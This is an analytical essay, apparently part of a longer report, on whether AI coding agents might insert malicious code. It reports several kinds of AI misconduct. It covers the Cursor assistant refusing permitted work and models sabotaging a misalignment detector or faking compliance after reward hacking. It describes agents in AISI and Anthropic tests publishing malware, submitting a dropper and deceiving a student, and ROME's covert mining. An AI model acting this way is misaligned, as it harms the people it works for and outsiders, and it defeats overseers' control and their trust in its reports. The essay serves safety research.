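People who worry about long sessions often cite an exchange from November 2024, when a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults. After a long series of ordinary questions, Gemini called him a burden on society and told him to die. CBS News reported the story, and Google said the reply was nonsensical and violated its policies.

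Nothing in the published conversation asked for abuse, so this is a real example of unrequested hostile output. It is much weaker evidence that the conversation's length caused the hostility. The conversation had covered the abuse and neglect of older people, which may have made hostile language more likely. Nobody can tell from one transcript whether the same question would have had a normal answer in a new session. Gemini was also handling an enormous number of conversations, so even a tiny chance of such a reply that didn't rise with length would eventually have produced one, and people share shocking replies much more than ordinary ones.

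The other story involves a user of the agent program Cursor who was building a racing game. In March 2025, he complained on Cursor's forum that the assistant had refused to continue after about 750 to 800 lines and told him to write the logic himself so that he would understand it. Ars Technica compared the reply to the advice that experienced programmers give beginners on sites such as Stack Overflow. Another user on the forum had never seen such a refusal, despite having files of more than 1,500 lines.

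The most likely explanation is that something in the session made the model continue in the style of a teacher's answer. The session's length may have contributed, but the other user's experience suggests that length alone wasn't enough. A refusal is also nearly the opposite of hidden malicious code, because the user sees it immediately. No model wrote harmful code in either story, so neither can show that long programming jobs lead models to write it.

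### From worse code to malicious code

The evidence that quality declines over long, repetitive output is fairly good, but a growing number of mistakes doesn't imply that a model will eventually write something malicious. Most ways for code to get worse are harmless or careless, while a malicious function needs several unusual steps that all serve the same purpose.

The password function needed four such steps, each with an invented chance of one in a thousand. Suppose that a long session doubles the chance of every unusual step. An ordinary flaw that needs only one, such as leaving out a check, becomes twice as likely, while the password function becomes 16 times as likely. In a project with 5,000 functions, the expected number of ordinary flaws would rise from 5 to 10, and the expected number of password-stealing functions from 5 billionths to 80 billionths. A decline large enough to make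 malicious code a practical concern would first fill the project with ordinary bugs.

Some malicious code needs fewer steps, such as one wrong web address or an extra condition in a login check. But random mistakes rarely benefit a particular outsider, so a general decline in output quality would mostly add ordinary bugs.

The calculation would change if something pushed the errors toward the same result. If the existing code already collects passwords and opens a connection, the remaining steps become much more likely, and a model that tends to continue the code it is given might complete the function. A change in the model's overall behaviour, which training on bad examples can cause, would also affect all the steps together. In both cases, the length of the output could make the problem worse but wouldn't cause it.

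None of the studies of long runs was designed to look for malicious code. Shukla and colleagues sorted flaws into 12 categories, such as memory errors and faulty encryption, but had no category for deliberate backdoors. Their reviewers would probably have remarked on a function that stole passwords, but a sample of 400 versions of ten small programs could reveal such code only if models inserted it fairly often. Laban and colleagues measured whether content survived, and Hägele and colleagues measured which tests passed.

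A direct experiment would have a model write a very large project and ask for the same set of functions early and late in the work. Half of the late requests would include the model's accumulated work in the context, and the other half would be made in a fresh session. At the invented rates in the table, a researcher would need about 625,000 lines of late output to find ten malicious lines, and ten million lines of early output to find the same number. Coding agents can produce that much, but the researcher would also need an automatic detector with very few false alarms.

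### Fresh sessions and the growing code base

The context's length limits how much drift the context can cause. Qwen3-Coder-Next's context, for example, holds about 26,000 lines. If the chance of a bad line doubled every 100,000 lines, it would rise by only about a fifth by the time the context filled. The drift in the table would therefore need either a much steeper rise within each session or some way of carrying the effect from one session to the next.

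Starting again with a clean context removes old mistakes along with everything else. Keeping only the recent turns helped the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment for the same reason. Sub-agents offer similar protection. Automatic summaries are less certain to help, because a summary that drops a bad function from the context may also drop the instruction never to log passwords.

Code remains in a project even when a model starts a new session. Laban and colleagues had a model make each edit in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones, and damage to the document still accumulated because each session started from the version the previous one had produced. A coding agent likewise builds on work from earlier sessions whenever it reads an existing module to learn the project's conventions.

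Suppose that an agent writes 200 data-access modules, and each has an invented 1 percent chance of introducing a particular flaw. If the agent writes them independently, we would expect two flawed modules. If it instead bases each module on the one before and copies any flaw it finds there, we would expect about 114. The chance of introducing the flaw stays at 1 percent throughout, but later modules are more likely to be based on a flawed one.

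Regular review works well against this kind of spread. If someone checked the latest module after every 20 modules and fixed any flaw in it before the agent continued, the expected number of flawed modules would fall from 114 to about 20. Shukla and colleagues recommend a stricter schedule, in which a developer reviews the code after the model has revised it at most three times.

A malicious function could spread through a code base in the same way if it got into a module that the agent used as a pattern. The agent could then copy it just by following the project's style, without malfunctioning again. But each copy would give a reviewer or a network monitor another chance to detect it, and they would very likely detect 200 modules that all contact the same unfamiliar server.

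## Models that turned malicious after training on something else

A long session would have to make several unusual steps more likely at once before a model wrote the password function. Training can do that more easily because it changes the weights the model uses for every answer. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad example had made it behave badly on subjects that weren't in the examples. They called this emergent misalignment.

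### Insecure code and hostile answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests that didn't mention security. Every answer contained only code, with a security flaw and no comment or warning. One request was for a function that copies a file. The code in the answer copied the file but also let every user of the computer read, change and run the copy.

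The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so in more than 80 percent of new tasks.

The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and to discard incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did about 20 percent of the time. It advised a user fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models almost never gave such answers.

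The team chose these questions because they bring out the effect, so 20 percent isn't the rate to expect in ordinary conversation. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Hostile advice is very different from malicious code, but the share of misaligned answers rose when the models were asked to format them like code, either as JSON, a common data format, or as pieces of Python. With the Python format, even models that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions gave some misaligned answers.

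The experiment came closest to producing malicious code with a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. After fine-tuning on the insecure examples, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their questions inside a small web application. The model might then list harmless things it would do as ruler of the world and include the command "sudo rm -rf /", which deletes everything on a computer. The command was only text in a list, though a program that ran it would be malicious. The researchers tried to exclude such answers from their count because the answers were too similar to the training examples.

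Stopping training early wouldn't reliably prevent the problem. The team tested the post-trained version of the Qwen model after every ten steps of fine-tuning. Its programming results and its answers to the questions changed at different times, and there was no obvious point at which it had learned the task but not the wider behaviour.

### The same code with a different request

Fine-tuning alone doesn't cause emergent misalignment. Models that Betley and colleagues trained in much the same way on secure code didn't become misaligned. In a more informative control, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. A model trained on these pairs didn't become broadly misaligned either. The flawed code was the same as in the original training data, so the difference must come from how the answer relates to the request.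 The researchers suggest that the intent implied by the examples is what matters.

In the same study, models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment as the model trained on insecure code, which usually still refused openly harmful requests. A model that refuses to write malware when asked may therefore still write harmful code that nobody asked for, and a safety test made up of harmful requests would miss this.

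An earlier attempt to produce unrequested misbehaviour, the 2024 post *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs*, drew the criticism that its training had given the model a motive. That criticism is harder to make here, because the training answers contained only code. In a later experiment, they contained only numbers. The team had GPT-4o continue sequences of numbers under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy on the 14,927 resulting sequences. Many included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The new model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data.

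### Whether bad advice leads to bad code

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment without fine-tuning on code. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time.

It isn't known whether a model trained on bad medical advice also writes worse code. If it does, a developer could damage a coding model with data that no security scanner would check. CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure depends on a similar effect.

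Researchers have found internal features that seem to drive several kinds of harmful behaviour at once, so training a model on bad medical advice could strengthen one of these features and affect its code too. The effect may be small, because emergent misalignment is strongest when a task resembles the training data, and writing a data-access module has little in common with a conversation about medicine. A researcher could test this by giving ordinary programming jobs to two copies of a model, one trained on good medical advice and the other on bad, and comparing their code.

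### Training that rewards cheating

Few developers would accidentally train a coding model on 6,000 insecure answers, but reinforcement learning on programming tasks is routine, and a model can cheat on some of the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues, a group of 21 that included people from Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research, studied the consequences of such cheating in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025).

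The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. The model also began to reason about harmful goals and to fake compliance with safety rules, though the researchers never trained it to deceive anyone. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* quotes the researchers' list of the model's behaviors, which also includes sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues.

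The researchers ran the model as a coding agent and asked it to help write code for the study itself. Without being asked to, it sabotaged the task by producing a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, one that would let harmful behaviour through while appearing to work. The Decoder's account supports the claim that such training can lead to sabotage, but it doesn't report how often this happened.

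In another test, the model worked as a customer service agent with access to a database. One customer request contained an encoded message from a supposed hacking collective, which offered to free the model from its constraints if it installed a backdoor. CyberScoop reports that the model declined. In its written reasoning, the model considered that declining might mean missing a chance to remove its safety constraints, but decided that the risk of being caught was too high. A backdoor installed in this test wouldn't have been spontaneous, because the message asked for it.

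Anthropic also tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward. According to The Decoder, this only partly worked. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming, which matters more to a company that uses it to write code.

#### What was artificial about it

The researchers deliberately supplied the hints and trained the model on tasks with tests it could exploit, so the study can't show how often ordinary training would lead a model to cheat. A developer who noticed such widespread cheating could also fix the tests before continuing training.

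The task the model sabotaged was also unusual. It was a tool for detecting misalignment, which could expose the model's own behaviour, so a model trying to avoid detection would benefit from weakening it. Sabotaging data-access code for a customer database would bring no comparable advantage.

Models can commit sabotage in laboratory tests without special training by the researchers. In tests from July 2026, Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had secretly replaced values in a training pipeline with zeros and admitted this only when asked directly. But that task was also AI research rather than routine software.

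#### An independent replication

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

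The researchers then measured misalignment in ten ways and averaged the scores. Eight of the scores came from an automated auditor that put the model in a range of difficult situations. In another test, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In the last, a trading assistant could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the assistant's role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to, so reinforcement learning on programming problems isn't enough by itself to cause the effect.

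This replication makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to Anthropic's models. But blackmail and false accusations are different from writing malicious code, and none of the ten scores measured how many malicious functions a model wrote in ordinary programming jobs.

#### Permission to cheat

Changing a few words in the training prompt made a large difference to how misaligned the model became. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the unwanted behaviour as acceptable. Jose and Stastny used the same method, and one of their prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

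The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating backfired in Anthropic's experiments, where the models that learned to cheat despite them were the most misaligned. Anthropic already uses prompts that permit cheating when it trains Claude, as a safeguard against cheating that the company fails to notice.

It isn't clear how widely inoculation prompting works. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, on different models, found no measurable benefit. The method also doesn't stop the cheating.

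### The inferred author

Training on insecure code does little damage to a model's general behaviour if the user asked for the code, and the same is true of training on cheating if the instructions allow it. One explanation for this puzzling pattern is that training changes the model's prediction of what kind of writer produces its answers.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this idea in detail. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then makes one character, a helpful assistant, the most likely source of its answers. To predict the effect of a new training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. They list earlier discussions of the idea, including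 *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023). Conditioning a predictor means giving it evidence and taking the predictions that follow. In the persona selection model, the training examples are the evidence.

#### A small calculation

Suppose there are only two possible writers, one malicious and one careless. Each training answer changes the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious writer) / P(answer | careless writer)

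Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the malicious writer puts a flaw in 90 percent of programs and the careless one in 30 percent. The malicious writer is then three times as likely to produce a flawed program, so finding one triples the odds that the writer is malicious. The careless writer is seven times as likely to produce a sound program (70 percent against 10), so finding one divides those odds by seven.

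| Ten training examples (invented rates) | Effect on the odds of a malicious writer |
|---|---|
| 10 flawed, none sound | multiplied by about 59,000 |
| 5 flawed, 5 sound | divided by about 69 |
| 10 flawed, but the user asked for flaws | no change |

The last row assumes that both writers would give the user the flaws requested, so the answers provide no evidence about which one wrote them. This matches the control in which users asked for insecure code. At these rates, the programs are evidence of malice only if more than about 64 percent of them are flawed. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. The rates used here are invented and others would give a different threshold, so the similarity between 64 and 75 is a coincidence, but the calculation shows why sound examples can cancel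 out flawed ones.

Marks and colleagues think the view that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

#### Evidence from inside the model

If this explanation is right, fine-tuning on bad examples should strengthen something the model already learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, looked for such a change inside GPT-4o. They found a feature, or recurring pattern of internal activity, that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening the feature made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

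This supports the idea that fine-tuning brings out an existing type of character. It also suggests how a model could take all the unusual steps of the password function together, since a malicious character in the training data would collect the password, open the connection and hide the function for the same purpose.

#### Ordinary bad code is less blatant

The insecure-code examples look more deliberate than the flaws in most real software. The line that gave every user access to the copied file wasn't needed to copy it. The Django login function that returned too early, by contrast, could easily have been a mistake. A set of thousands of answers with unnecessary dangerous lines, and no sound answers, suggests sabotage far more strongly than a normal code base does.

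Normal code is also more mixed. About a third of the Python snippets in Fu and colleagues' study had known weaknesses, well below 75 percent, although the two figures measure different things. A model trained on such code should be more likely to imitate a careless programmer, who writes vulnerable code by mistake, than a malicious one.

Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security also led to emergent misalignment. In another experiment they cite, training on incorrect answers written by people instead of a model also produced broad misalignment, but the misaligned models tended to be incoherent, which would make them easier to notice.

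#### Beliefs that didn't help

Jose and Stastny's main experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the inferred-author explanation. If permission in the prompt keeps cheating from looking malicious, teaching the model beforehand that cheating is acceptable should work too. They generated about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged in a debate.

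After learning to cheat, however, models that had seen the documents were more misaligned than models that had not. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the overall measure, while the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, all four would outscore all five only once in 126 times. Part of the gap came from the blackmail test, on which the documents had raised scores even before reinforcement learning, but the difference was still statistically significant without that test.

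Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment instead of replacing it. In a separate trial, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and models that learned to cheat adopted those positions. New associations therefore seem easier to add than old ones are to remove. A model's stated opinion of cheating also didn't predict how learning to cheat would affect it, which complicates testing.

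#### Whether characters explain everything

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no text from which to learn a character. As developers use more reinforcement learning on language models, that training might also give the models goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression.

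This affects what we should look for in code. A model that imitates a human saboteur would probably write recognisable malware, but one that has learned only to maximise a score would have no reason to steal passwords unless doing so raised the score.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

If models learn characters from text, stories about dangerous AI could teach them to act like dangerous AI. For example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, with words about a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips. This is a standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI, and the model's training would not plausibly have rewarded it.

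Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One model used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, the researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved badly or well, amounting to about 1 percent of the data. They then gave each model situations in which it had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. Some situations came from articles and had matching synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had none.

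| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than those about bad behaviour. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent may mean only that the choices became less systematic. On the textbook questions, the documents about bad behaviour made no difference.

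Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that training on bad behaviour early may make it easier to correct in post-training. However, some other ways of adding bad examples caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

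The tests gave small models multiple-choice questions, and none involved writing code. The results show that text about AI can affect what a model chooses, but a story about a rogue machine doesn't teach a model to prefer putting a backdoor in a billing system.

Later training can also outweigh such text very quickly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about fictional dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes according to a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, and the figure fell to 13 percent.

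Both versions knew the charter and endorsed it at similar rates in conversation, but one usually ignored it when choosing a ship. The job was fictional and the training was much simpler than a commercial developer's. If coding models behave similarly, though, a few badly designed programming tasks could affect their behavior more than a lot of text about AI.

### What would have to go wrong in ordinary training

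Flawed tests are the most plausible starting point for a model to turn malicious this way. A developer would have to reward cheating often enough for it to become a habit, and fail to notice or correct it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, points out that the large studies don't establish whether the cheating comes purely from reinforcement learning or already exists in a weaker form after earlier training. If it already exists, fewer flawed tasks would bring it out.

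The training would also have to make the cheating look like a violation. Permitting the cheating in the prompt seems to prevent much of the wider misbehavior, at least in some models. In Anthropic's results, the worst combination was forbidding the cheating and then rewarding the model for it anyway.

A company could in principle cause the problem by fine-tuning a model on its own software, without any reinforcement learning. The threshold in the mixed-data experiment suggests that most of the examples would have to be insecure, which is unlikely even in a neglected code base. The exception is a company that deliberately collects vulnerable programs, for instance to train a model for security testing. It can reduce the risk by including training requests that ask for the flaws.

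The misalignment would then have to persist through the rest of training. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a modest amount of further training on good examples noticeably reduces it, even if the examples come from another field. Anthropic's model shows how such training could fail, since its behaviour improved in conversation but not in programming. Pre-release tests would also have to miss the problem. Tests based on conversation would easily catch a model that recommends hitmen to users, but one that misbehaves only as a coding agent could pass them all.

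Finally, the misaligned model would have to put harmful code into work that gives it no particular reason to do so. This step has the least evidence. The model in the insecure-code experiment wrote flawed programs because its training examples contained them, and Anthropic's model weakened a tool for detecting misalignment, which a misaligned model would have a reason to do. Researchers could test this step directly by giving a reward-hacking model several thousand forms, tests and data-access modules to write, giving the same jobs to a copy trained on tasks it couldn't cheat on, and counting the malicious functions in each set.

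## Agents that wrote malicious code to complete a task

A model without a malicious character may still write malicious code because the code helps it finish a task. During 2026, researchers and companies described cases in which agents ignored limits to complete a task. In the mildest cases, agents searched for an answer that they were supposed to work out. In the most serious case, an agent published malware that ran on strangers' computers.

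### Looking for the answer instead of working it out

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding agents 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. The projects' developers had already solved these problems, so Gui kept their solutions out of the test environment. The agents had no network access, and the stored history of each project ended at the starting version. The agents could read files but not change them. Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families each tried every task three times. Gui also ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison.

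Gui sorted the agents' searches into three levels. The lowest was looking through the project's history for changes made after the starting version. The next was examining the version-control system's raw storage for deleted changes. The highest was searching the rest of the computer, outside the project, for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

Nearly every model looked for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The only two tasks that drew no such searches were simple ones, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label for an image format. Gui doesn't calculate an overall rate of cheating, but lists the kinds of search that each model made on each task. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one suspicious search on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on one. That task was to repair a build system, which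 gives an agent a good reason to check the installed packages. It was also the only task of the 20 on which Opus 4.8 did anything that Gui's method flagged.

In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the fault and tried to download their version. When that failed, it checked whether the project's history contained the fix. It then stopped looking and worked out a solution from the code.

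Many engineers would also look for an existing fix first, so these searches are better evidence of a preference for shortcuts than of a willingness to break rules. Because the agents couldn't edit anything, the experiment couldn't show whether they would have written harmful code. Gui argues that the models learned to search this way in training environments that accidentally contained the answers, but the study didn't test this explanation. It cites other audits in which cutting off network access didn't stop the searching, but instructions that named the forbidden sources reduced it.

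### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

A team at the Chinese company Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train a coding agent called ROME. The team wrote in its technical report that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and had used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither was part of any task it had been given. The company's firewall had detected suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced the traffic to moments when the agent was running code.

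If the account is right, ROME came closer to inserting malicious code unasked than the agents in any of the hacking tests described below, because its job had nothing to do with attacking computers. But the account is brief, and outsiders can check little of it. An intruder on the servers, or a file containing hidden instructions, could also produce mining traffic. The team attributed the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning, but mining cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent pass a programming test. ROME is therefore a poor example of an agent that broke rules to finish its work, and the reason for the mining remains unexplained.

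### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has published a much fuller account of a case from July 2026. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into one of them and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

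Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or about 3 percent. The other five models didn't do so in any of their 44 runs. The runs could affect one another, so these figures are imperfect estimates of each model's tendency. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

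#### The malware in the bug fix

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with its target. It found a developer whose email address happened to match something in the range's network records, and wrongly concluded that the developer's open-source project was part of the exercise. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent expected to gain control of its target by infecting the project. It submitted a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainer can accept or reject) that looked like a bug fix but contained a dropper. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people will later install.

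A student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the dropper and warned the maintainer. The agent denied that anything was wrong and tried to deceive both of them. SC Media reports that the student didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code on an isolated system and confirmed it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

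The agent also emailed developers, sometimes with malicious files, and hid instructions where it expected other people's coding agents to read them. AISI found no resulting harm. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the last version of the malware depended on an address inside the simulated network, so it wouldn't have worked elsewhere, but that earlier versions could have compromised the project's developers or users. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance stopped the attack.

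#### Why the agent did it

AISI concluded that the agent was trying to solve the challenge. Nobody had instructed it to deceive people. The task was hard, and a setup mistake sometimes made it harder by giving agents on the more difficult range the instructions for the easier one. Those agents wrongly believed they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods, but this can't be the whole explanation, since agents with the correct instructions sometimes did the same.

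The test conditions also made the attack possible. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened, but AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

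AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters.

It is debatable whether the agents broke any rules. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* concludes, based on the prompt that AISI published, that they instead found loopholes, doing what was asked in a way that the requester didn't want. OpenAI notes that the prompt did list the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, although it didn't explain what the agents could do on the internet. Loopholes would still be a concern in routine work, because an ordinary request, such as one for a customer form, leaves far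 more unsaid than AISI's prompt did and wouldn't usually forbid sending malware to strangers.

The dropper is only partly spontaneous. Nobody asked the agent to attack this project, but its task was to attack a computer, which normally involves writing malicious code. In the later runs, agents that followed messages from earlier agents were also acting on instructions they had read, which is closer to prompt injection.

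AISI says it will work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, on an outside review. AISI has also changed its methods. It disabled internet access in a later test of newer OpenAI models, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. That test also had a setup error, which gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended.

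### The package that ran on 15 systems

Malware from one of Anthropic's own tests reached other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. In each, the model had to find a secret on a simulated network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

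In one of the three, Mythos 5 found a document in which a fictional company told its employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model then published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, as a slopsquatting attacker would. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these companies leaked its access credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's database.

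Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the model had apparently believed that everything it found was simulated. In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation and took a harsher view. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and partly to recklessness, in which it was willing to risk harm to finish the task. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

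Anthropic found evidence of bias by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately and asking whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to be real, but in the original run the model had identified it as real in only 1 percent of its actions.

Researchers also changed the evidence in front of the model at the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, then let it continue. With stronger signs of a real network, the model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. Its behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs. A plain statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of runs it still looked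 for a simulated way to publish it.

When Anthropic reminded the model, immediately before a harmful action, that only the named systems were part of the task, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. It stopped 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. These results suggest that the model's own earlier actions made it more likely to continue, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long arithmetic tasks.

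Anthropic's conclusions about what the model believed are much less certain. They rest on the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions, and tools for reading its internal activity, though the company considers the evidence from those tools inconclusive. Anthropic says it found no sign that the model had goals beyond the assigned task. At the company's request, METR is to investigate the incidents independently.

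### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The incidents show what agents can do, but they are too few to give a reliable rate. In September 2026, AISI published results from repeated simulations of the same kind of behaviour, using a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, but this time the models could not reach any real systems.

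AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were part of the task. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Unclear instructions can't explain those runs, but a model that has noticed it is in a simulation may be less likely to stay within the limits. AISI regards this possibility as the main weakness of its results.

Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company could easily create the same situation by leaving a coding agent unattended and having software answer its questions.

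OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results can be accurate because they come from different tests, but they show that a zero in one setting is weak evidence about another. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

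### Whether this would happen in routine work

The agents in the AISI and Anthropic cases had the job of breaking into a computer, so malicious code was the obvious tool, and their error was in choosing the target. An agent writing a data-entry form has no comparable use for malware, which wouldn't make the form work or help it pass its tests. A stolen password wouldn't help finish the job either. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use for much the same reason, and adds that its released products have filters that the tests lacked.

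Routine programming also tends to offer easier ways to cheat than writing malware. An agent that can't get a form to pass its tests can fake the result, which takes less effort and doesn't attack anyone. In Anthropic's hacking tests, by contrast, the agent had to find a secret that it couldn't make up. Better tests would make faking harder, which might make harmful methods relatively more attractive. But an agent can also go back to doing the work, as GLM-5.3 Flash did when it couldn't download FFmpeg's fix.

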